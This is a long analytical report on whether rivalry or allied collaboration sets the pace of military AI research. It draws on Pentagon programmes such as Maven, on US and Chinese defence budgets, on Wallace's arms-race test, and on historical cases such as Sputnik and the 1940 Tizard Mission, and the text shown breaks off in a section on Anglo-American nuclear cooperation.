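# Rivalry and alliance as drivers of the speed of military AI research

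## Military AI, its rivals and allies, and how speed is measured

Military AI is artificial intelligence built or adapted for armed forces and intelligence agencies. It includes software that finds vehicles in drone footage, programs that help a headquarters plan an operation, and drones that steer themselves to a target. States work on it partly because they fear what their rivals are building, and many also share research, data and testing with allies. Rivalry and alliance could each plausibly speed up the work or slow it down. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because "speed" can mean several things, and a country may be fast in one sense and slow in another.

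### What military AI is

Military AI has no settled definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) uses "AI" as a catch-all for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought, such as recognising objects or producing language. A few systems now in use show how broad this category is.

The best-known military AI system is the Maven Smart System of the Pentagon, the US defence department. It began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery (Reuters, in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). The software company Palantir then turned it into a platform that merges satellite pictures, drone video, radar and intelligence reports and marks likely targets on a screen. It also proposes which weapon to use on each target (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's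 Maven AI as a core military system*). Palantir says people still select and approve the targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so in 2024 the Ukrainian army developed attack drones that can guide themselves without it. The AI has to run on the aircraft, since the aircraft may have nothing else to rely on. The Pentagon, by contrast, uses its GenAI.mil portal to offer its three million soldiers and civilian staff commercial chat models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for jobs such as research and drafting.

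*Stop Saying "AI"*, a paper from February 2026, uses the military as its main example of the problems with discussing AI systems under one name, and argues that people should name the particular system they mean. Even for a narrower label such as "autonomous weapon", states have no agreed definition. Diplomats commonly describe it as a weapon that, once someone activates it, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore wanted the UN talks in Geneva to require all three abilities, for fear that a looser wording would include guided missiles. Most other states thought that "identify" would narrow the category too far. Any count of autonomous weapons, or of government spending on them, depends on the definition chosen.

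Much of the technology behind military AI has no military origin. AI is mostly dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to universities. Companies do most of the research behind the large models that armies now adapt, but universities still write most AI papers (68% in 2024, against 11% for industry).

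### Three clocks

It helps to time research, development and fielding separately. Research time is how long it takes to find new methods, such as a better way for software to recognise a tank under camouflage. Development time is how long engineers take to turn methods into a working system. Fielding time is how long it then takes for military units to receive that system and start using it.

Fielding rarely happens on a single date. Maven started in 2017, but until October 2026 the US Marine Corps had a licence only for selected commands, which could reach the system only through one secret network. A new agreement opened it to the whole service, including reserves, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Some steps in fielding also take much longer than others. Stanley has said that new contracting methods cut the time to choose a vendor from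 months to days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven*. The security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks can still take up to 18 months. The need for computing power also slows fielding. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it needs its own secure centres, which another senior official, James Mazol, called one of its biggest challenges in Harper's account. Scholars and officials call an organisation's ability to buy, test, trust and use something new its adoption capacity.

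A policy can speed up military AI by one measure and slow it by another. For example, a defence ministry worried about a rival might let its programmes start building before the technology is ready. Development then begins sooner, but engineers have to finish the research under a programme deadline, and military units may wait longer for the system than they would have otherwise.

The Pentagon's fast track for prototypes and early fielding, the "middle tier of acquisition", aims to finish programmes within five years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), 18 of them started with immature technology. Seven of the eight on the track at the time of the audit still had technology that needed more work, and some programmes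 have ended without producing anything a unit could use. The auditors want programmes to start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately first. Their figures do not prove that the fast track caused the delays, since ambitious programmes might have run late on any route, and they cover weapons in general rather than AI. But starting with immature technology could delay AI programmes too.

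### The usual yardsticks

Nobody publishes direct measures of the speeds at which military AI advances, so analysts use substitutes. Spending is the easiest to find. The US defence budget for fiscal year 2026 had a separate line for AI and autonomy for the first time, worth $13.4 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that $9.4 billion of this was for unmanned aircraft and only $1.2 billion for supporting AI software.

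Money is also an input, and spending it does not always produce anything useful. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for too often judging success by money spent. One of its examples is an augmented-reality headset for soldiers, a programme with an estimated cost of $1.8 billion. The first two versions, almost 10,000 headsets in all, did not do what soldiers needed, although the programme's eight years would count as progress if measured by spending. The Army is putting the headsets in storage and may use a few for tests.

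Papers and patents measure the pace of research more directly. Stanford HAI credits China with 17.8% of the world's AI papers in computer science in 2024 and the United States with 7.3%. China also receives more patents, but American patents have more influence on later ones. The United States contributed to 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and China to 41. The paper count is limited to English-language work and lacks a country for 39% of the papers, and the list of most-cited papers changes as citations build up. A worse problem for measuring military research is that neither count separates military from civilian work, and armed forces have strong reasons to keep their best results out of journals.

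A third approach is to compare the models themselves. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, according to Fudan University's summary of the Stanford figures. The two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Such comparisons are very useful for tracking the commercial frontier, but they date quickly and are almost no help in judging whether a navy has any such model aboard its ships.

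The measure of speed closest to what a soldier would care about is the time from an agreed military need to the first fielding of something that meets it. Bryce Barros recommends this measure for AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), a brief from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. He would pair it with proof that the equipment performs as required, and he warns against counting demonstrations, because a successful experiment does not by itself put anything in users' hands.

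This measure has its own faults. Major US weapons now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, but that average covers ships, aircraft and missiles, so it is a poor guide to software. It is also probably too low. GAO found programmes that had postponed interim milestones without moving their delivery dates, and it expects the average to rise. A firm figure exists only once a programme has finished, and by then it reflects decisions that officials took years earlier. The measure also covers only the time to the first unit, so a system that one battalion has can score the same as one that the whole army has.

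In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered staff to track how fast the department deploys AI. He also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That target is easy to check, but the count begins when a company releases a product, whether or not any unit has asked for it. User numbers are also hard to interpret. Mazol put Maven's users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, whereas Tom's Hardware reported more than 20,000 active users in between. Perhaps one source counted accounts and the other regular users. Neither figure shows how much users rely on Maven.

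### Rivals, allies and the terms for what passes between them

Rivalry is competition between states that each see the other's military gains as a threat. An arms race is abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the arms or military spending of states reacting to each other. Scholars have set numerical thresholds for "abnormally fast", and states can be rivals for decades without reaching them.

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with the British and German navies. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid a coast or cut off a colony. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior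 German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany aimed its navy at Britain, but thought the British overlooked how much their own fleet threatened German trade and colonies.

According to Jervis, the dilemma's severity depends mainly on what a state stands to lose if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive falling behind for a while need not match its rival's every move. Opponents of a crash programme to build an American hydrogen bomb believed the United States was in that position, while advocates foresaw near-certain catastrophe if the Soviet Union built one first. Hegseth's view of AI is much like the advocates'. In his January strategy he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite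 do what people intend.

Allied collaboration is shared research, data, testing, production or standards between states with a security partnership. A spillover, which requires no agreement, occurs when one party's research benefits another without payment, as when engineers in one country build on a method published by a laboratory in another. Spillovers can lead to free riding, where a state spends less because a partner's effort already protects or informs it. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to exchange data and work together. Export controls are legal limits on selling or sharing technology abroad. Governments aim them at rivals, as with the American limits on advanced chips for China, but the same rules sometimes hinder allies.

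The main actors are these:

- The United States produced 50 of the notable AI models of 2025, more than any other country.
- China came second with 30, and it pursues "military-civil fusion", a state policy of drawing civilian technology into the armed forces.
- Russia has fought a full-scale war against Ukraine since 2022, in which both sides depend heavily on drones and on jamming them.
- NATO is the alliance of 32 North American and European states that have promised to defend one another.
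- AUKUS has one pillar for nuclear-powered submarines and another, Pillar 2, for advanced technology such as AI and autonomy, where Barros sees a risk of much activity and little equipment.
- Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing arrangement between the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### Which force moves which clock

Rivalry, companies, allies and war could each explain some of the timing in Maven's history. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who set it up in 2017, was worried about China's military use of AI. Google supplied the early technology but pulled out in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. NATO acquired a version in March 2025. The number of users then doubled within months, which Mazol attributed to the war with Iran.

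Rivalry and alliance might each speed up some parts of military AI development but not others. Fear of a rival might increase funding and get a system into service sooner without producing any new methods. Allies might pool good research and then spend years agreeing on who may see the data. An explanation therefore needs to identify which force affects which measure of speed, and how much of the change would have happened anyway.

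## The case that rivalry sets the pace

Many officials and some scholars think that military technology advances quickly mainly when a government fears a rival. A threat makes research easier to fund, because legislators who would reject a research budget on its merits will vote for it as defence. It weakens domestic opposition to the change. It lets officials judge whether their own programme is behind by comparing it with the rival's. It also makes leaders willing to take risks they would refuse in calmer times, such as buying a system before engineers have finished it.

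### Creative insecurity

New technology meets opposition at home because it hurts some people. Firms lose sales, workers find that their skills are worth less, and an officer may learn that the army no longer wants the kind of unit he has spent his career learning to command. These people often have enough influence to cause delay. Many economists think that the right domestic institutions, such as patent laws, stop them from getting their way. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor (2007), in *National Innovation Rates*, reviewed decades of research on this and found no institution that reliably explains why some countries innovate faster than others. Studies of the United States credit military procurement, antitrust enforcement, small firms and universities, but none of these figured much in Japan's post-war success.

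Taylor proposed his own answer, "creative insecurity", in his 2016 book *The Politics of Innovation*. He argues that a country innovates quickly when the threats it faces from abroad outweigh the tensions between groups at home. The foreign threat may be military or economic, as when a country depends on imported fuel and must export to pay for it. If the threat is serious enough, people who stand to lose from a new technology accept it, or others overrule them, because falling behind would hurt everyone. If the tensions at home are worse, the losers can block the change. Israel and Taiwan fit the theory well, since both have hostile neighbours, few natural resources and strong technology industries. But the theory also implies that a badly threatened country may innovate slowly if it is divided enough.

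Taylor's 2007 paper gives the rivalry view less support because it links innovation to friendly ties, namely imports of capital goods, foreign investment and educational exchanges, especially with the United States.

### Sputnik and ARPA

The standard historical example began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. A rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. President Eisenhower was calmer than Congress and the press, but he could not ignore the alarm. Congress roughly tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation within a year and passed a law to pay for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

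The alarm also helped to settle a quarrel inside the Pentagon. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had rocket programmes and did not want a central agency to control them. In February 1958, four months after Sputnik, Defense Secretary Neil McElroy overrode them and created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), whose first jobs included space and missile defence. Leaders also took more risks. In December 1957 the United States tried to launch a satellite, in front of the press, on the first Vanguard rocket to fly with all its stages live. The rocket exploded on the launch pad.

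All four parts of the argument appear in this story, but the threat sped up some things more than others. The first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958 on a rocket that the Army had been developing for years. The administration had chosen the Navy's design over the Army's, but after Sputnik it let the Army try. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore sped up the launch by allowing the Army to use technology that already existed.

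ARPA took longer to affect research. It became important for AI in 1962, when it hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose office later funded early AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie. Licklider mostly wanted people to be able to work with computers directly, and he was not trying to keep up with a Soviet machine. Rivalry led to the agency's creation and justified its budget, but its managers' freedom to back long-term ideas probably mattered as much to the science.

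The Soviet Union was also a poor benchmark, because American politicians overestimated its arsenal. They spent the next few years warning of a "missile gap", but by 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

### What officials say now

Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to AI in his strategy of January 2026. In the Department of War memo, he used the slogan "speed wins" and ordered the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He called for removing "blockers" in data sharing, security approvals, contracting, hiring, and testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in law. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to show users a first result. One of them, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

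Three days later, at a SpaceX site in Texas, Hegseth said that America's "potential adversaries are running a wartime arms race" while the country ran a "peacetime science fair". According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he also wanted his chief technology officer to tell him every day whether the country was gaining or losing ground in the technology competition.

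Other officials name China more often. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has warned that China is investing "upwards of $300 billion" in energy and computing for AI, according to the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times. President Trump gave the pace of development in China and other countries as his reason for wanting a $1.5 trillion defence budget, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*. Some outside analysts read the AI strategy the same way. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the strategy rests on a single premise, that whichever side learns and fields fastest will win.

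Hegseth talks about autonomous weapons in much the same way. In December he asked Congress to fund autonomy and drones "so we can win this new form of warfare", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. Senator Joni Ernst questioned the pace at a hearing in May, saying that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than its directive on autonomous weapons had allowed for, as The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports.

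Chinese military writers make a similar argument about America. They expect wars to become "intelligentised", with AI built into sensing, command and weapons, much as computer networks were in the earlier "informatised" stage. In its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", accused the United States of provoking competition, and warned that China risked a "technology surprise" and a widening gap with the leading militaries. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) notes that some Chinese scholars go further and imagine a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions. So each country's officials can point to the other's plans to justify their own, which is the security dilemma Jervis described.

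These statements are good evidence of how officials justify speed, but weaker evidence of what causes it. A defence secretary who wants a larger budget has an interest in describing a race. Parts of Hegseth's strategy also fit the rivalry view poorly. He never names China in the unclassified text, and he assumes the United States is already ahead. He describes the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", which would mean that American companies set the pace.

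### Wallace's test

Military spending offers one way to test rhetoric about an arms race. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the competition itself and not from domestic forces, and the countries must be roughly comparable in strength, with closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, spending grows by more than 10% a year, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25%.

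Scharre applied this to AI and concluded that there was no arms race. He accepted that the United States and China might meet the other conditions, but thought the spending was far too small. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Companies were spending much more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and thought it could still do harm, for instance if states cut corners on testing.

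The conclusion was reasonable in 2021, but the argument combines two measures. Wallace's test concerns how fast a country's total military spending grows. The 0.7% figure is a share, so it shows only that AI could not have been driving the total. A small budget line can grow very quickly without noticeably changing the total, and that growth may be a sign of rivalry even if it falls short of an arms race in Wallace's sense. It therefore makes sense to check both AI spending and the whole budget.

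### The 2026 figures

According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) in fiscal year 2027, up about 24,000% from the $225.9 million it received in fiscal 2026. The group tests drones and the software that coordinates them.

The percentage probably exaggerates the change. At a March hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), a senator mentioned "significant funding" that Congress had given the group through a separate budget law, so the true base may be higher.

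Much of the money is also not for AI. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $53.6 billion of it under "Drone Dominance", within a $102.5 billion request for "next generation technology and autonomy". The table rearranges the figures from that request.

| What the money would buy | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| AI computing, including government-owned infrastructure | 46.0 |
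| Drones for air, land and sea | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics for drones | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Staff, training and upkeep for drone forces | 4.3 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Hegseth's pace-setting AI projects | 0.5 |

The items that are plainly AI come to about $49 billion, or $53 billion with the drone software, and almost all of that is for computing. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) reports a combined $58.5 billion for AI and a project to link the sensors and weapons of all the services. On either count, AI would take up around 4% of the Pentagon's request, up from 0.7% in 2020. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the 2020 one covers only research and development and the new ones include data centres, but the rise is probably too large for that difference to account for all of it.

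The whole $1.5 trillion military budget request is 66% above the 2026 base of $901 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Wants the Largest Military Budget, Worth $1.5 Trillion* (2026, in Arabic). That comparison leaves out about $150 billion that Congress added separately for 2026. With it, the increase is about 43%, still far above Wallace's threshold.

China's growth is steadier. Beijing announced a 7.2% increase in its official defence budget for each year from 2023 to 2025, when inflation was very low. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race. The official figure leaves out some military spending and does not show AI separately, so China's AI budget could be growing much faster. Still, three identical increases do not suggest that Beijing is reacting sharply to each American move. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides,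 and the public figures show it on one side at most.

### Requested money and real money

Most of the American surge is still only a request. Just $1 billion of the DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the ordinary budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion in total this way. *Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House adopted, by two votes, a budget resolution with only $60 billion for defence. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November midterm elections, in which the Democrats won control of Congress from January.

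The prospects have since worsened. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether the Republicans had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large defence reconciliation bill was probably no longer viable. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by "different vehicles".

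The DAWG would get much less from the regular budget. A draft Senate bill would give the group an additional $3 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If that comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, the DAWG would have about $4 billion, 7% of what the Pentagon wanted but nearly 18 times the group's listed 2026 funding.

Removing the reconciliation money also lowers the administration's total request, to $1.15 trillion. That is about 9% above the 2026 total including the extra $150 billion, before inflation, and so just below Wallace's threshold. Race-level growth in US spending would therefore require money that Congress has not approved and probably will not approve in the form requested.

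### China, current wars or domestic politics

Even where spending has grown, rivalry with China may not be the cause. Prospective defense spending fell by hundreds of billions of dollars after the midterms, though China was as strong as before. The likely new chair of the House Armed Services Committee is now talking about a $1 trillion cap, according to *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026). The spending package's biggest obstacles had been within Trump's own party, so the dispute was not simply between a party that fears China and one that does not.

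Taylor's theory can accommodate the package's failure. If innovation depends on foreign threats outweighing domestic quarrels, the quarrels may be larger for now. But the theory predicts little unless someone can measure both in advance. Otherwise any budget result fits it, because success can be attributed to the threat and failure to domestic division.

Current wars also explain a good deal. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the House meant its $60 billion largely to replace munitions and pay for active conflicts, and Thune summed up the defence hawks' case as "we're running out of everything". *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when Hegseth announced the command in September, he presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting, and drew his lesson from Ukraine.

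The Pentagon's drone programmes allow a rough comparison of how fear of a future war and the demands of a current one affect the speed of fielding. The Biden administration announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023 to counter China's advantage in numbers, and promised thousands of cheap drones within two years. Press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. The DAWG then absorbed Replicator. In 2026, during the war against Iran, the Pentagon sent its Middle East command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 24,000 counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). The later programme could build on the earlier one's work, and many of these systems may contain little AI. But the comparison suggests that fighting speeds up fielding more than peacetime rivalry does.

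Iran and Russia are rivals too, and Russia's war supplied the lessons from Ukraine. The rivalry view still holds if it refers to hostile states in general, but the narrower claim that competition with China sets the pace looks weaker.

### From money to speed

Even approved money can take a long time to spend. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence money to contracts or other uses. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that this was slower than with ordinary appropriations. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said one reason to fund the DAWG through reconciliation was the freedom to choose when to commit the money. That freedom makes sense when technology changes quickly, but it also means that a large 2027 budget might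 not put many more drones in service that year.

The new command is a better test of whether a threat helps leaders overrule opponents. It would have "service-like authorities" to buy equipment, so it would take over work that the Army, Navy and Air Force now do separately, much as ARPA did in 1958. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that Hegseth has set a target of 1 October 2027, a year after the announcement, and plans to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. McElroy set up ARPA four months after Sputnik, but a small research office is much easier to create than a four-star command. The new command also needs a change in the law, and support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Its planners say that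 Hegseth can delegate some existing powers if the law does not pass.

Extra money would most clearly speed up military AI by easing the shortage of secure computing centres, which James Mazol called one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges and which the $46 billion request is meant to address. It would do much less to shorten security approvals, which take up to 18 months. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might shorten them if it has the power to waive the rules that cause the delay.

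## The case that allied collaboration sets the pace

The Pentagon wants $46 billion for AI computing. Some of that money would buy chips that American companies design and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes on Dutch machines. People who stress this kind of dependence think the speed of a country's military AI research depends more on its partners than on its rivals.

People who think allied collaboration sets the pace argue that no single ally has everything military AI requires: researchers, chips and the tools to make them, data from combat and sensors, test ranges, and factories. In their view, allies who pool these things avoid duplicating work, and a company that can sell to several armed forces can justify a larger investment than one with a single customer. They add that if allies agree on technical standards, one system can serve all of them.

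### Who has what

In *Forging an Alliance Innovation Base*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Kliman, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020) make the American case for allied collaboration. By an "alliance innovation base" they mean a community of allies that develop technology together and jointly keep it from China. They thought China was about to outdo the United States in money, scientists and data, and that America could only "tip the scale back in its favor" by working more closely with allies. The members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, together spent more than two and a half times as much on research and development as China. But the allies do not act as one country, and China's spending has risen a great deal since. The Japanese government paid for the study, which gives Japan the leading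 role among the allies.

*Democracies’ Advantage*, a law professor's guest essay for CSIS, another Washington think tank, is more confident. The author describes an "innovation coalition" of large economies such as the United States, Japan, Germany and South Korea, and smaller ones such as Israel, Taiwan and Switzerland. Apart from China, every country that excels on the usual measures of innovation belongs to it, and the author expects it to keep its lead if its members stay committed to free inquiry and open markets. This comparison uses research spending as a share of GDP and US patents per head. Both measures favour small, rich countries over China, which can do poorly per head and still have more engineers than any other country.

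Allies also contribute little to the models themselves, since the United States and China produce most of the notable ones.

Israel, Singapore and South Korea had the highest concentrations of AI talent in 2023, according to CSIS. Training a specialist takes years, and a government cannot easily hire another country's experts for classified work, so it often needs that country's cooperation.

Only TSMC makes certain high-performance chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced machines for making them. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea are among the largest makers of the memory that AI processors need. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and, even with its own designs and engineers, began volume production there only in late 2024. ASML's Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought an equivalent of its best machines to market.

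Ukraine probably has more drone video from a war with heavy jamming than any of its partners. Another country could film tanks on a training ground, but it would have to fight an enemy to record one that is trying to hide. Sensor data are spread across more countries, and Kliman and colleagues proposed that the United States and Japan pool selected government datasets for companies in both countries.

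Australia's Woomera desert test range is about the size of England, and Britain has no empty land on that scale. Australia invited Britain to watch tests of the MQ-28A military drone there, according to the UK government's *Australia-UK Defence Industry Dialogue* (2026).

At the same meeting, the two countries agreed to work on supplying Britain with munitions and the explosives and propellants they contain. European governments have learned since 2022 that plants making these products expand slowly, because they need special machinery, permits and trained staff.

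Much of this exchange is ordinary trade. American companies can buy chips from TSMC without any joint research programme. The list of inputs is good evidence that losing its allies would slow the United States down, but much weaker evidence that collaborating with them more would speed it up. Whether more collaboration would help depends on the other three steps.

### Duplication, markets and standards

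Britain and the United States duplicated work on radar. In September 1940 British visitors told American scientists about Chain Home, the radar stations that guarded the British coast, unaware that the US Navy had developed a nearly identical radar. Earlier sharing could have spared one side the work.

Duplication can also be useful, because separate teams try different approaches. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) describes how the US Army's Signal Corps experimented with magnetrons, vacuum tubes that generate short radio waves. In 1936 it decided that the available ones were too weak to detect aircraft, and turned to longer waves. If the allies had run a single programme on the Signal Corps's advice, it might have abandoned magnetrons too. Sharing may also tempt a partner to do less research of its own.

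A joint market suits AI well because software costs a lot to develop and almost nothing to copy. If a target-recognition program costs $200 million to develop and one army puts it on 1,000 drones, development adds $200,000 to the cost of each drone. If five armies each put it on 1,000 drones and split the development cost, it adds $40,000. NATO's leaders promised faster joint procurement at their Ankara summit in July, according to Clifford Chance's *The NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026).

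But governments like to buy from their own companies, and American export rules discourage allied firms from sharing technology. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), American changes to a foreign product can bring it under US control. Kliman and colleagues thought this gave allied companies a strong reason to keep their best technology at home. The AUKUS defence ministers said in May that they wanted to shorten the list of technologies that still need licences (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*, 2026).

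AUKUS is trying out common standards on underwater drones. Pillar 2's first "signature project" is a set of payloads for them, such as sensors and weapons, with deliveries due to start in 2027. Each country will first build payloads that fit all three countries' drones, and later the three will develop some jointly, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*. For ten payloads and ten kinds of drone, a common interface would cut the number of integration jobs from 100 to 20, because engineers would adapt each payload and each drone once instead of adapting every payload to every drone.

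Ministers present allied collaboration as a way to go faster. In December 2025 the AUKUS defence ministers promised to "inject pace and focus on delivery", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). Six months later the British defence secretary, John Healey, said "we're stepping on the accelerator", according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told companies in June that defence "is strongest when we combine the ideas", assets and industries of both sides of the Atlantic, as The Brussels Times' *NATO presses defence industry as more firepower needed to meet security needs* reported. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), the allies said they were developing an "interoperable transatlantic warfighting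 cloud" and adopting "powerful AI models".

These statements are weak evidence that collaboration is fast, because ministers who have to promise more speed twice in six months are probably not getting enough of it. In his brief for ASPI, Barros suggests that the AUKUS partners start from a shared military problem, check whether equipment they already have or plan to buy could solve it, and use joint experiments only for problems that equipment can't solve.

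### The Tizard Mission

The best historical evidence for the alliance view is the Tizard Mission of 1940, when Britain gave the United States some of its most valuable military research. Short-wavelength radar can use an antenna small enough to fit in an aircraft, but early in 1940 neither country had a tube that could generate short waves with enough power. On 21 February the Birmingham University physicists Henry Boot and John Randall tested a new kind of magnetron, a copper block with six cavities around a central cathode. It produced about 400 watts at a wavelength of 9.8 centimetres. Engineers at the General Electric Company's laboratory in Wembley heard about it in April. By 29 June they had tested a sealed, more powerful version suitable for radar sets, according to the IET, a British engineering institution.

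France had just fallen, and Britain could not spare the factories to mass-produce its inventions. Sir Henry Tizard, a leading government scientist, proposed giving the secrets to the Americans and relying on their industry. Churchill had doubts but agreed. The mission's scientists and officers landed in Canada on 6 September. Britain handed over a magnetron, the design of a fuse that sets off a shell near its target, details of Frank Whittle's jet engine, and a memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls on how an atomic bomb might work.

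On 19 September, at a hotel in Washington, the Americans admitted that their short-wave radar could not advance for lack of power. The British then revealed the magnetron. When they demonstrated it at Bell Telephone Laboratories on 6 October, it produced 10 kilowatts, about five times the power of the tubes intended for a new American radar, at four times their frequency. By mid-November Bell had made several copies.

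The Americans needed a laboratory to develop radar sets around the magnetron, and in October they chose the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Radiation Laboratory opened there at the end of the year with early funding from Alfred Loomis, a banker turned physicist, according to MIT News' *How the Tizard Mission paved the way for research at MIT*. It later employed more than 4,000 people and used magnetrons in over 100 radar systems. By early 1941 American and British aircraft were carrying the new radar, according to Imperial College London's *The Tizard Mission*.

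The new radar was in the air about a year after the first test in Birmingham, and only around half a year after the box arrived in North America. Fielding it in quantity took longer. The laboratory's SCR-720 radar for night fighters entered service in 1944, and most of the German bombing of Britain was over before the new sets were in production.

The Americans might eventually have developed the cavity magnetron on their own. Scientists in at least 12 countries had studied magnetrons before Boot and Randall began, and two Soviet researchers published a similar design in 1940. But Japan, which had some of the best magnetron research of the 1930s, was slower to turn it into radar. Brittain partly blames poor cooperation between the Japanese army and navy and the lack of a central laboratory like MIT's.

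### Britain cut off, 1946 to 1958

Britain also led at first on the atomic bomb. It was the first state to decide to build one, in September 1941, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The British were so sure of their lead that they had no enthusiasm for President Roosevelt's proposal of a joint project. A year later they lacked the steel and skilled workers to build even a pilot plant for separating uranium. By then the Manhattan Project was growing fast, and the Americans had become reluctant to let the British in. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored collaboration, and British scientists helped build the American bomb.

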